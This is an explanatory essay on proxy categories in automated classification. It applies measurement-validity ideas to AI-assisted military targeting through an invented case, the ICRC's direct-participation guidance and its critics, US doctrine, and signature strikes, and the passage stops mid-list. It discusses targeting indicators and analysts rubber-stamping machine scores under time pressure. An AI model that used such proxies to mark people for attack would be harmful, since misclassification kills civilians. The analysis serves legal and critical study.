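# Proxy Categories in Automated Classification: Lessons from the Law on Who Counts as a Combatant

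## From a legal idea to a category a machine can use

Automated classification is the use of software to sort people, objects or events into categories. A bank may sort card payments into honest and fraudulent ones, and an army at war may sort a town's residents into those its soldiers may attack and those they may not. Often nobody can directly observe the category itself, such as "fraudster" or "combatant". The software instead uses a stand-in it can detect, such as a spending pattern or a phone's movements, chosen by a person or institution. A category defined by such stand-ins is a proxy category. Military targeting is a hard case because lawyers disagree about who belongs in the category and a mistake can kill someone.

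Airwars, a British monitor of civilian harm, published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* in July 2026 with the AI Now Institute, a US research group. It shows the parts through the invented case of a man called Christo. ("Kill chain" is military jargon for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.) Two neighbouring countries are at war. The attacking side, "the Military", watches an enemy town, where its software has marked a disused community centre as suspicious because unmarked trucks come and go. A phone enters the area and sends a text in a regional dialect. The duty translator is away, and a machine translation containing the words "launching soon" triggers an emergency protocol. Telecoms records tie the SIM card to Christo, who is thirty.

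The Military's software rates residents from 1 to 10 on their "likelihood" of belonging to the Opposing Army and classifies anyone at seven or above as a member. Christo already has a seven. An analyst gets three minutes to check the evidence: two Facebook posts that seem to endorse the Opposing Army, six calls to its members in two weeks, three trips past a major base, and Facebook connections, about 30% of whom are soldiers. The analyst skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the rating, although nothing the analyst has read shows Christo carrying a weapon or taking an order.

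The story is fiction and its publishers campaign on the subject, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. However, Airwars says the technology is in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

### Whom soldiers may attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, requires warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and fighters and to aim attacks only at fighters and other military objectives. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out this duty for wars between states. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities.

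In a war between states, uniforms settle most cases. An army has rolls, ranks and a payroll, so whether a man belongs to it has a definite answer. His uniform is also a proxy for membership, but a very good one, because he puts it on deliberately and has a reason to keep it on. If the enemy captures him disguised as a civilian, he may forfeit prisoner-of-war status.

Fighters are harder to identify in a non-international armed conflict, meaning one between a state and an organised armed group or between such groups. Members of these groups often dress like everyone else, live at home and hold ordinary jobs between operations. The treaties for these conflicts protect civilians without defining who is a civilian, and they create no combatant status. How much involvement makes a resident a lawful target is therefore a matter of interpretation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC),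 the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of IHL, proposed tests for this in 2009, and military lawyers have argued over them since.

Christo lives in the kind of war where classifying people is easier, because a personnel file records whether he is a soldier. The Military cannot open that file, so his score is an estimate of what it contains.

### The chain from construct to record

Someone makes a choice at each of the eight steps from the legal idea to the strike and its aftermath: construct, operational definition, proxy, label, score, cut-off, action and record.

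The construct is what a system's users want to identify but cannot observe directly, here "person who may lawfully be attacked". States defined it in general terms through treaties and practice, but whoever commissions the software still has to choose whom to look for within that definition. The Military could have looked for members of the enemy army, for civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, or for people about to launch an attack, and each choice covers a different set of people.

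An operational definition is the rule an institution adopts for deciding who falls under the construct in practice. A rule for "member" should specify whether the term includes a reservist who has not reported for duty or a civilian mechanic who services the trucks. It should also specify how to treat an army medic, who is a member but whom the law protects from attack. Commanders and their legal advisers are the natural people to write this rule. Airwars describes no such rule in Christo's case, and the omission is realistic for machine learning in general. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, finds that researchers and practitioners often seem to jump from a broad idea to an instrument for measuring it.

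The next step is to choose a proxy, an observable feature or record that the system uses in place of the construct. Developers and intelligence staff choose it, mostly from data they already hold. The Military uses calls, friendships, posts and travel, though it could have required evidence closer to military conduct, such as a sighting with a weapon. Some proxies are cruder still. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun 2024), a paper for the peace research institute SIPRI, warns of systems that use age, gender or race as indicators of combatant status. In the Airwars story, software analysing a drone feed classifies four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" from their size and gait.

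A model that learns from examples also needs labels, the categories attached to past cases. To teach a model what a soldier's phone record looks like, someone must give it the records of people already labeled as soldiers. Those could be prisoners whose identity the army has confirmed, people named on a captured payroll, or people whom analysts only suspected. The last group is probably the largest, and its labels are the least reliable. Reporting on Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants, has raised this issue.

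The best direct evidence of how people choose proxies and labels in practice comes from outside the military. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they chose the outcome a model should predict. Most started from the data at hand, tried an outcome, and swapped or combined outcomes until the result was good enough. Hardly any began with a definition and then gathered data to fit it. They weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, cost, and how easily the model would carry over to another site, and they tended to compromise on validity more readily than on performance. One participant required a minimum of 0.7 on a common accuracy statistic, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That statistic compares the model's output with the label, so a model can meet the minimum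 even when the label is a poor guide to the construct. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, and none worked on targeting. Still, an army has less power to collect clean data about its enemy than a school has about its pupils, so the pressure to make do with available data is unlikely to be weaker.

The score is the number the model gives a person, meant to show how strongly he resembles the labelled cases. Developers choose the type of model and the scale. They could report a probability checked against known outcomes, with a margin of error. Christo's score is just seven out of ten, with no margin of error, and it need not mean a 70% probability.

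Someone then sets the cut-off, the score above which the system flags a person. In Christo's case, the system flags scores of seven or higher, but the cut-off could have been eight. A higher cut-off spares more civilians but misses more soldiers, so whoever sets it decides how to trade one error against the other.

The action is what people do with the flag. Formally, the choice belongs to the analyst, who may reject the rating, and to the command that signs off. But whoever designed the procedure had already narrowed that choice by allowing three minutes, rather than time to keep watching or wait for the translator. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that this means much. In Democracy Now!'s interview on *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*,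 she argued that people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking the evidence, which is known as automation bias. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot legally use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping the required precautions.

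The last step is recording the result. After a strike, the attacking force usually writes the first assessment, which can list a dead man as a fighter, a civilian or unknown. If developers later train a model on that entry, it becomes a label, and the chain starts again from its own output.

### Measuring what nobody can observe

Social scientists have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, since intelligence and ideology are no easier to observe than membership of an army. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought social scientists' tools to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They start from the premise that any measure of an unobservable construct rests on assumptions about how the construct relates to things people can observe, and that the measure can fail to match the construct.

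They begin with height, which looks too simple to need any theory. Each reading ĥ equals the true height h plus an error ε:

ĥ = h + ε

The average of many readings approaches h if the errors scatter evenly around zero, but not if they tend in one direction. Men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, and men do so more often and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles would give a precise but wrong answer. Even for height, someone has to decide what to measure, since sitting height may matter more than standing height for a person who uses a wheelchair.

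Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, is a construct in the strict sense. Its simplest measure is income. Whether income is a good measure is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it captures. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of construct validity.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Income as a measure of socioeconomic status |
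|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive ranks above a barista. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income omits wealth, education and occupation, so a rich artist who earns little ranks too low. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures that have already stood up to testing? | It agrees partly with fuller indices, and the gaps point to what it omits. |
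| Discriminant | Does it track some other construct more closely than it should? | A perfect correlation with gender would be a warning. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | It gives some idea of what people buy, at least at the top and bottom of the range. |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers already know about the construct? | People with low status tend to have worse health, but students from wealthy families have low incomes and good health. |
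| Consequential | What happens to people when someone uses it? | A grant for low earners would reach some of those same students. |

Reliability, a separate requirement, means that similar inputs should give similar outputs. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, a change too large to reflect a real difference in teaching ability.

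Christo's score does well on face validity, because a young man with friends in the army who keeps driving past the base looks like a soldier. Face validity is about all that anyone can test in three minutes, since testing the other kinds takes outside information and more time. Testing discriminant validity, for instance, would require checking whether high scores just pick out sociable young men in a town with a large base, where almost everyone knows a soldier in wartime. Agreement with a second system would help only if that system had passed a test and did not use the same phone calls as evidence.

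### Three faults with different remedies

People who complain that a classifier is "inaccurate" may mean any of three things, and the repairs have little in common.

One kind of error is an inaccurate measurement of something whose definition is agreed. Khlaaf recounts a case from an Associated Press investigation in which an Israeli system for translating intercepted Arabic translated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught the mistake. Nobody disputes what the word meant, and a better translator would have got it right. The phrase "launching soon" in Christo's text may be an error of the same type, and so may the link between Christo and the SIM card, if he had lent the phone to his brother.

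A measure of the wrong construct is harder to notice because better data do not fix it. Even if every call, post and journey in Christo's file is accurate, the file shows how closely he associates with soldiers, which does not establish that he is a member of the Opposing Army. The story contains a second error of this kind. The operator has to confirm that Christo poses an imminent threat, but the score estimates whether he belongs to the Opposing Army. The operator confirms the score and treats both questions as settled.

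The last possibility is that people disagree about the construct itself. Suppose Christo were instead in a non-international armed conflict, and the Military knew everything about him, including that he delivers food to an armed group twice a week and has never carried a weapon. Competent lawyers with all these facts could still disagree about whether soldiers may attack him. Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs "essentially contested". Their example is fairness, where competing mathematical formulas turned out to express different ideas of what fairness is. *Position* similarly distinguishes conceptual debates, about whether a definition expresses what its users intend, from operational debates, about whether the instrument fits the definition.

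Two thought experiments usually separate the faults. The first supposes that every input is free of error. If the misclassification disappears, it was noise. If it persists, the second supposes that everyone involved knows all the facts about the person. If they would then agree on the right answer but the system would still give a different one, the system was measuring the wrong thing. If they would still disagree, the construct is in dispute, which no engineer can fix. Somebody with the authority to choose a definition has to do so and take responsibility for it.

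A real system can have all three faults at once. Wallach and colleagues concede that when two instruments built on different definitions disagree, it can be difficult to tell whether the definitions or the instruments are to blame. More AI will not remove the need to choose a definition. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), on measurement in economics, notes that a researcher can now have a model draft many scoring rubrics for one concept, each with slightly different boundaries. Choosing a rubric then means choosing a construct, and the researcher cannot rely on the model to determine which one answers the question.

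### When a value judgment is hidden

In judging these systems, a value judgment means a choice that the facts do not settle and that shifts harm between people. Whether one translation program misreads fewer messages than another is a question of fact. Whether scores run to 10 or to 100 is a choice, but in itself it harms nobody. Setting the cut-off at seven rather than eight is a value judgment because it puts more civilians at risk in order to miss fewer soldiers, who might otherwise kill the Military's own people. Data can show how many civilians and soldiers are at stake, but not how much added risk to civilians is justified to identify one more soldier.

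Such a judgment is hidden when the people who must answer for a decision, or those it harms, cannot tell that someone chose among alternatives. Often this happens because nobody wrote down a definition. The choice is then recorded only in the instrument, in a guideline for annotators or a line of code, where, as *Position* points out, few people other than machine-learning specialists can get at it. Mathematical form has a similar effect. Jacobs and Wallach object that when disputes about values are framed as disputes about formulas, they become inaccessible to the people most likely to bear the consequences.

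Borrowing a target or metric also hides the judgments built into it. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues proposed to predict whether university applicants would reach a grade average of 3.0, because other teams had used that figure. Another used the standard accuracy metric for a tool that marked essays on a six-point scale, then found that the model never gave a six. The metric had led to this result, although nobody had decided that no pupil deserved top marks.

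All of this can happen without bad faith. Most of the developers interviewed did think about validity, though they lacked the vocabulary for it, and they accepted flaws more readily when the stakes seemed low. Guerdan and colleagues also doubt that real projects can follow the ideal of settling a definition before turning to the data. Wallach and colleagues accept that teams will have to revise a definition that proves costly or unworkable. They argue that developers who say they already think about their assumptions should find it little extra work to write them down, and that doing so lets other people check them.

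An army also has a reason to keep its definitions secret from the enemy, who could avoid the proxies if they knew them, but this does not explain why the army's own analyst should not know the definitions. Christo's analyst can confirm or reject a seven, but cannot find out who chose seven or whether "member" was meant to include the man who delivers the food.

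## Who may be attacked: the ICRC guidance and its critics

Military lawyers have argued for more than twenty years about whether people like the man who delivers the food may be attacked. The treaties protect civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but none of them defines taking a direct part. Between 2003 and 2008, the ICRC and the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, held five expert meetings on the question. At each one, 40 to 50 lawyers from armed forces, governments, universities and other organisations took part in a personal capacity.

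The experts never agreed on every point, but Nils Melzer, the ICRC legal adviser who had run the process since 2004, wrote a text that the ICRC's Assembly adopted in February 2009. Melzer's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) is an attempt at an operational definition of "person who may lawfully be attacked", and contains ten recommendations with a commentary. In the foreword, the ICRC's president stressed that the views were the ICRC's alone and that the text was not binding, since only states can make law, by treaty or by custom.

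### Three tests for a single act

For civilians who act on their own, the Guidance considers only specific acts, not sympathies or connections. An act counts as direct participation only if it passes three tests.

The threshold of harm is the easiest to meet. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity or, failing that, to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects. Likelihood is enough, so a shot that misses still counts. Military harm is defined broadly and includes clearing the enemy's mines, tapping the high command's telephones, and guarding captured soldiers so that their comrades cannot free them. Refusing to work as an informer does not qualify, because withholding help is not harm. Cutting off a town's water does not qualify either if it has no military effect and injures nobody, although it may well be illegal.

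Direct causation is the requirement that decides most cases. The act must bring about the harm in one causal step, which excludes work that only builds up a party's capacity to fight, such as growing its food, lending it money or making its ammunition. Whether the work is indispensable does not matter. People who supply food to an armed force do not participate directly, even though the force cannot fight without it. One of several lookouts at an ambush does participate directly, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. Because modern operations divide the labour, an act also meets the requirement if it is an integral part of a specific operation that causes the harm. In a drone strike, the person who marks the target and the radio operator who relays the order both participate directly, along with whoever fires the missile.

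Melzer illustrates the boundary with a civilian who drives an ammunition truck. He is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities if he delivers to a firing position at the front, but not if he carries the same cargo from a factory to a port. Soldiers may still destroy the truck on its way to the port, because ammunition is a military objective, but they must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm when they judge whether the attack is proportionate.

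Belligerent nexus, the remaining test, means that the act must be designed to support one party by harming another. A bank robber who shoots at police does not meet this test, and neither do refugees who block a road an army needs by crowding onto it. People who block the same road to help insurgents escape do meet it. The test concerns the purpose of the act rather than anyone's state of mind, because soldiers cannot read motives in the middle of an operation. A child, or a man acting under duress, can therefore lose protection, while a driver who does not know that his truck contains a bomb keeps it.

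### Loss of protection over time

A civilian who passes all three tests loses protection for the duration of the act, including preparations for that particular act and the journeys there and back. Once he has hidden his rifle and gone back to his farm, soldiers may no longer target him, but he loses protection again if he joins another attack. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". Melzer insists that it is part of the law's design, because even repeated participation does not allow a reliable prediction of what a civilian will do next.

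The revolving door would be hard to defend for a full-time guerrilla, because he would be protected from attack every night while the soldiers he fights would not. The Guidance therefore does not count such people as civilians for as long as they have a continuous combat function. This means a lasting role in the group that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of direct participation. A new recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can qualify before his first battle. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians, as do people who smuggle, make or repair weapons outside specific operations, however heavily the group depends on any of them. A member regains protection by leaving for good. He does not have to announce that he has left, and can show it by moving away or taking up purely political work, for instance.

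Armed forces cannot observe a person's function directly, so they have to infer it. Melzer suggests relying on uniforms, distinctive signs, certain weapons, and repeated participation in circumstances that point to a lasting role. He expressly rules out family ties and "abstract affiliation" as too prone to error and abuse. Beyond that, he leaves the choice of proxies to the forces in each conflict, provided they can reliably tell members from civilians.

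Members of regular state forces, by contrast, may be attacked because they have enlisted, whatever their job, unless they are medical or religious staff. An army cook may therefore be attacked even in his barracks, whereas the Guidance does not allow attacks on an insurgent group's cook.

### What the experts considered and dropped

That contrast troubled many participants, and the ICRC had other options. Melzer's summary report of the *Fifth Expert Meeting on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2008) records the arguments without naming the speakers.

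Several experts wanted persistent part-time fighters to lose protection between attacks as well as during them. They described a man who fires on a convoy, goes home, hides his weapon and waits some weeks for the next one. They thought soldiers might forgive him once or perhaps twice, but after a third attack would regard him as having joined the fight permanently. The proposal's supporters disagreed about how to tell when such a man had stopped. Some relied on whether he still intended to fight, while others relied on his record of attacks, which would count against him until he clearly gave up fighting.

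Their opponents answered that the words "for such time" were plain, and that soldiers could not know how often a given farmer had fought. They also recalled the Central American civil wars of the 1980s, when forces passing through a village might conscript its men for a while, so that one man could fight for several sides in quick succession. Proof that he had fought would not show whose side he was on. The ICRC agreed and left the proposal out.

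A 2006 draft had instead divided an armed group into "combatant" and "non-combatant" members. The full-time cook would have been a non-combatant member, whom soldiers could not attack. Some experts feared that the word "combatant" would suggest a right to prisoner-of-war status, so the organisers withdrew the distinction and restricted "member" to people with a combat function. At the 2008 meeting, others objected that the ordinary meaning of "member" is far wider. One pointed out that in many conflicts forces had killed civilians as "members" because they shared a religion or a political party with an armed group. The organisers conceded that they had perhaps dropped the earlier distinction too quickly.

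The broadest proposal was to attribute the combat function to the group. If an organisation had a distinct military wing, everyone in that wing would be a target, including its cooks. One argument for this was that in operations against terrorist groups, soldiers could rarely establish people's names and functions until they collected the bodies. However, someone would still have to decide which individuals belonged to the wing, and according to the report, the group-wide rule is not necessarily less individualised than the test it was meant to replace.

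A few experts objected from the other side. One thought targeting by membership had no basis in the treaties, and would have accepted it at most for people who wear a uniform, carry weapons and live in barracks.

### The 2010 exchange

In 2010 the *New York University Journal of International Law and Politics* published four critiques of the Guidance and a reply from Melzer. The critics were Kenneth Watkin, former head of the Canadian forces' legal branch; Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer; William Boothby, a lawyer in the Royal Air Force; and W. Hays Parks of the Pentagon. In *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010), Schmitt found parts of the Guidance useful but saw "serious shortcomings" in the three tests, on grounds of both law and "military common sense".

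Watkin's main complaint was that the Guidance treats armies and insurgents unequally. An insurgent group needs supplies, transport and administration as much as an army does, yet the Guidance allows attacks on everyone who does this work in an army's uniform and on hardly anyone who does it for insurgents. Melzer answered that armies also hire civilian contractors to cook and drive, and that these contractors keep their protection from attack. On this view, the insurgents' cook is comparable to the contractor, not the soldier.

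This answer is fair for a neighbour whom the group pays or frightens into feeding it, but weaker for a group that has ranks, barracks and a quartermaster's branch. The Guidance makes an exception for one such group. When part of an army mutinies, its old structure still determines who belongs to it, so the mutineers' cook remains a target. The best reason for treating other groups differently is probably that where fighters wear no uniform, a wider definition of membership gives the attacker more chances to be wrong about who is a member.

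Critics also objected to the Guidance's treatment of bomb-makers. Under the Guidance, planting a roadside bomb is direct participation, but assembling and storing one in a workshop is not. Schmitt considered this untenable. The experts all agreed that workers in an ammunition factory keep their protection, but they split over whether a man who builds improvised bombs for insurgents resembles those workers or is already preparing an attack. Melzer's position addresses part of the difficulty, because building a bomb for a particular attack counts as preparation for it. Extending the rule to bombs built for stock would make it hard to explain why factory workers should be protected. But this distinction depends on what the bomb-maker knows, which a soldier watching the workshop has little chance of finding out.

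Boothby argued that the ICRC had defined the period of lost protection too narrowly, especially for people who fight repeatedly. He and Melzer disagree less than it appears, because a series of attacks can itself be evidence of a lasting role in the group. Someone with such a role has a continuous combat function and does not regain protection between attacks. They still disagree about a villager who fights repeatedly but never joins the group. Melzer accepts that protecting him makes the soldiers' work harder, but argues that they must accept this because the alternative is to attack people in their homes based on guesses about what they will do next.

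The Guidance distinguishes between voluntary human shields who physically obstruct an attack and those who only make it harder to justify. Civilians who block a street so that infantry cannot pass may be participating directly in hostilities, but civilians who stand on the roof of an arms depot to deter an air strike are not. Schmitt attacked this distinction and Melzer defended it, and Just Security, an American legal forum, singles out their exchange as an important debate.

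Parks criticized the ninth recommendation, which limits force, even against a lawful target, to what is actually necessary. One of Melzer's examples is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and directs air strikes by telephone. He is taking a direct part in hostilities, but if the opposing side firmly controls the area, its forces may be able to arrest him at no extra risk. Melzer does not ask soldiers to take additional risks to capture an enemy alive. Parks denied that the law contained any such restriction, or that the ICRC had a mandate to propose it. At the 2008 meeting, several experts had warned that their governments were alarmed and that keeping the section could damage the whole project. The ICRC kept it, and could cite a similar 2006 ruling by Israel's Supreme Court. Where the recommendation applies, it also reduces the harm of misclassification, since a man arrested by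 mistake can be released.

### The American approach

The United States never adopted the continuous combat function test. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, compares the Guidance with the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual and, like Watkin, points out that soldiers in support roles may be attacked while most of their counterparts in armed groups may not.

The Manual, which the department first issued in 2015, removes the imbalance by widening the category. US forces may attack anyone who is formally or functionally part of an armed group engaged in hostilities. An oath, a rank or a uniform can show formal membership. Someone with none of these can still be a functional member if he acts on the group's orders, does work for it that a soldier would do for a state, or fights for it often or intensively enough. The Manual also rejects the revolving door for people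 with a pattern of taking part in hostilities, so they remain targets between their attacks.

A single rule for both sides is appealing, as is the freedom to weigh all the evidence together, but much depends on what commanders accept as evidence. Besides fighting and following orders, the Manual's indicators include entering safe houses or camps closed to outsiders, using the group's secret routes, and travelling with its members in remote places. These would often identify a fighter, but they would also fit a smuggler or a doctor. Signature strikes, in which the attackers do not know who their targets are, are based on similar reasoning from patterns of behaviour.

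### The case for a crude rule

Critics of the Guidance often accept that its distinctions make sense but argue that nobody can apply them. A patrol under fire has seconds to decide and little information. It can see a rifle, a uniform or a man running from a firing position, but not whether his role is lasting or sporadic, or whether the truck ahead is bound for the front line or a depot. A blunt rule based on visible facts may misclassify fewer people than a precise rule based on facts nobody can observe.

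Blunt rules have other merits. Commanders can teach them to young recruits, and investigators can check afterwards whether soldiers obeyed them, since it is easier to establish that a dead man carried a weapon than that he had a continuous combat function. Civilians can also understand them, and so know how to stay safe. The law already uses a blunt rule for state armies, where enlistment makes even a cook a lawful target.

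A rule that soldiers find absurd is also likely to fail the people it protects. If soldiers see the same man return to ambush them with impunity, they may stop believing in the distinction between fighters and civilians, and his neighbours will suffer for it. Françoise Hampson, who spent thirty years teaching the law of armed conflict to soldiers, students and humanitarian staff, argued in 2008 that if the rules made lawful fighting impossible, "the result would not be no fighting" (reproduced in Articles of War's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, 2025). Melzer uses the same reasoning to deny the revolving door to members of armed groups. He warns that giving them such an advantage over soldiers would lead to excessively liberal readings of the law or outright disrespect for it.

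These are good arguments for rules that depend on observable facts. They are much weaker as arguments for rules that let more people be attacked, although the two kinds of rule often go together. The most workable rule might be to attack only people who are visibly fighting, and it would expose fewer people than the Guidance does. When a military wing has no uniforms, belonging to it is no more visible than a combat function, so a rule that allows attacks on "anyone in the military wing" makes soldiers rely on someone's word, usually that of an informer or an intelligence analyst. The blunt rule for armies is accurate because their members wear uniforms, and it is far less accurate when applied to a group without them.

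### What the law requires in case of doubt

Under any of these definitions, soldiers will meet people they know too little about to classify. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, which applies to wars between states, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Melzer argues for the same presumption in other armed conflicts, and also when it is unclear whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation. Schmitt would instead treat borderline conduct as participation, to give civilians a reason to stay well away from the fighting.

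The Guidance gives no figure for how much doubt triggers the presumption. Melzer rejects the standard of a criminal trial. He asks for the certainty that someone can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to the soldiers or to protected people.

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and for eight years its Manual denied that the presumption existed. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on the West Point blog *Articles of War*, quotes the original wording, which said that customary law contains "no legal presumption of civilian status". Another post on the blog quotes the Defense Department lawyers' concern that a presumption would probably increase the danger to civilians and undermine respect for the law.

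On July 31, 2023, the Department of Defense reversed this position. Under the revised text, commanders must presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. In its announcement, the department added that the law still allowed commanders to act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they knew.

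Opinions differ on how much this changed. Michael Meier, a US Army lawyer, wrote that the presumption "already reflects U.S. practice", but a later contributor to Articles of War disputed this. A practitioner objected in the same series that doubt is almost always present in targeting, so lawyers cannot apply the presumption unless they know what degree of certainty overcomes it. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, Voss (2023) thought the change in legal interpretation was significant but likewise found its consequences for practice confusing.

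The practitioner has identified a real gap. If one telephone call to a known fighter is enough to "indicate" that a man is a target, the presumption protects only people about whom there is no information. If strong evidence is required, many attacks that commanders now consider routine would have to stop. A default rule sets the starting point for a decision, but the person deciding, or whoever sets the cut-off in a piece of software, must still choose how much evidence is enough to overturn it.

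### Ten roles under three rules

To compare the differences, suppose a rebel movement governs a town during a non-international armed conflict. It has an armed wing, a finance office, a police force and a civil defence service that digs people out of collapsed buildings. Three hundred people work or fight for it, each in one of ten roles. The drivers, cooks, recruiters, bomb-makers and lookouts take orders from the armed wing. May government soldiers attack these people at home while they are doing nothing for the movement? "Bare affiliation" refers to a rule that would permit an attack on anyone with any link to the movement, which the law does not allow.

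| Role | People | ICRC test | US approach | Bare affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time fighter | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bomb-maker who builds for stock | 5 | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Regular lookout at ambushes | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver who moves ammunition between depots | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cook | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recruiter | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Financier in the finance office | 5 | No | Disputed | Yes |
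| Police officer | 80 | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Civil defence worker | 40 | No | No | Yes |
| Occasional fighter, three ambushes in a year | 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **People exposed to attack** | **300** | **115 to 120** | **175 to 260** | **300** |

The American entries for the driver, cook and recruiter follow from the functional test, because soldiers do those jobs in a state's army. The financier is harder to place because, although an army has paymasters, he works outside the armed wing, and giving money to a war effort is not in itself direct participation. Police officers who only keep order are not taking part in the fighting, but they would become targets under both rules if the movement used them as troops. Lawyers can disagree about how much evidence of such use an attacker needs, and about whether one unit's conduct makes the rest of the force a target. The police account for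 80 of the 85 people in doubt under the American approach.

The total in the ICRC column could also vary more than its narrow range suggests. The guidance protects the occasional fighters from attack at home only if their three ambushes count as sporadic. An army that treats the same record as proof of a lasting role can add thirty people to its list while still following the ICRC's wording, which raises the total to as many as 150.

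## Inferring status from behaviour: signature strikes

An army that treats three ambushes as proof of a man's lasting combat role is inferring his legal status from his behaviour, but it knows who he is. In a signature strike, the attackers target people whose movements, company or appearance match a pattern, or "signature", that the attackers associate with militants, without knowing those people's names. A personality strike targets someone the attackers have identified beforehand, as in the 2011 drone attack in Yemen that killed the American-born Anwar al-Awlaki.

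Signature strikes became a regular American practice in Pakistan in 2008. Micah Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the Bush administration stopped requiring drone operators to confirm that they had found a particular leader. Operators could hit convoys that looked like those of fugitive al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders if they thought the risk to civilians was low. By that summer, one official said, the test was whether a strike "seemed reasonable". Barack Obama at first objected to killing people whom the CIA could not name, but he let the strikes continue in Pakistan and authorised them in Yemen in 2012. The CIA meanwhile renamed signature strikes "terrorist attack disruption strikes".

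### From an act to a status

Some conduct is enough by itself to make a stranger a lawful target. A soldier who sees a man fire a mortar has seen direct participation in hostilities and does not need to infer the man's role in an armed group.

Drone crews often have less evidence. According to *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), a blog post on Geographical Imaginations, a sustained "pattern of life" triggered strikes more often than a sudden threat did. After long surveillance, analysts conclude that someone's routine matches a fighter's, and the crew may then attack him on the road or at a meeting, when he is doing nothing hostile. His routine serves as a proxy for a continuous combat function, the lasting role that makes someone a target even between attacks.

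The inference depends on what the analysts consider normal. Shoker's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, draws on interviews with a handful of people who had served in these operations and spoke under pseudonyms. One of them, Corey, recalled that Afghans often worked their fields at night in summer, so there was about an even chance that the crew would hold fire. In winter, the same activity was suspicious, though a farmer with a good reason to be out could not have known this.

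Another interviewee, Taylor, said that militants had stopped using mobile phones and sent messages by hand, so analysts looked for routines that resembled a courier's. A door-to-door pedlar might have a similar routine. Amin Parsa argues in *Targeting in International Law* that the military uniform sustained the legal categories of civilian and combatant. Behaviour is a poor substitute for a uniform because people don't choose their daily routines to show the enemy which side they are on.

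### Heller's two tests

The US government has kept its signatures secret, so outsiders know them mainly from what officials, usually anonymous, have told reporters. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects examples from 2008 to early 2013. They range from unknown people assembling a car bomb in a compound to an official's joke that when the CIA saw "three guys doing jumping jacks", it thought it had found a terrorist training camp.

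Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer then at the University of Melbourne, compared the signatures with the law in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (2013). Scholars had paid signature strikes almost no attention, but he considered them important because they made up the vast majority of American drone attacks. In *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, he cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were senior enough for the United States to have known their names beforehand.

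In a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), Heller tests each signature for legal and evidentiary adequacy. A signature is legally adequate if, were it true, the person would be a lawful target. Its evidentiary adequacy depends on whether the attackers have enough evidence that it is true. A strike must pass both tests to be lawful under IHL. Heller also disputes the American position that IHL governs all these strikes. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law applies instead, and he concludes that it would forbid most of the signature strikes that IHL allows.

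The lecture report names two signatures, out of about fourteen, that Heller considers legally adequate. One is transporting weapons. Simply being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are armed. The other is being in a known al-Qaeda compound, although attackers may strike a mainly civilian compound only while someone is using it for military purposes. Even a correctly identified compound may contain people who are not targets. Taylor recalled a strike on militants that also killed two of their captives, one of them the aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. The Americans had not known the captives were there.

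"Facilitating terrorist activity" could pass or fail, depending on what it means. Heller would accept it for someone who guides an armed group, gathers military intelligence in enemy territory or supplies ammunition during hostilities. He would reject it for someone who recruits, spreads propaganda, raises money, or gives fighters food and lodging. His position is close to the ICRC's, but the broader American test of membership could cover some of the people he excludes. Two analysts could watch a man deliver flour, see everything he did, and still disagree about whether he was a facilitator.

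Heller rejects three signatures in all circumstances:

- being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity
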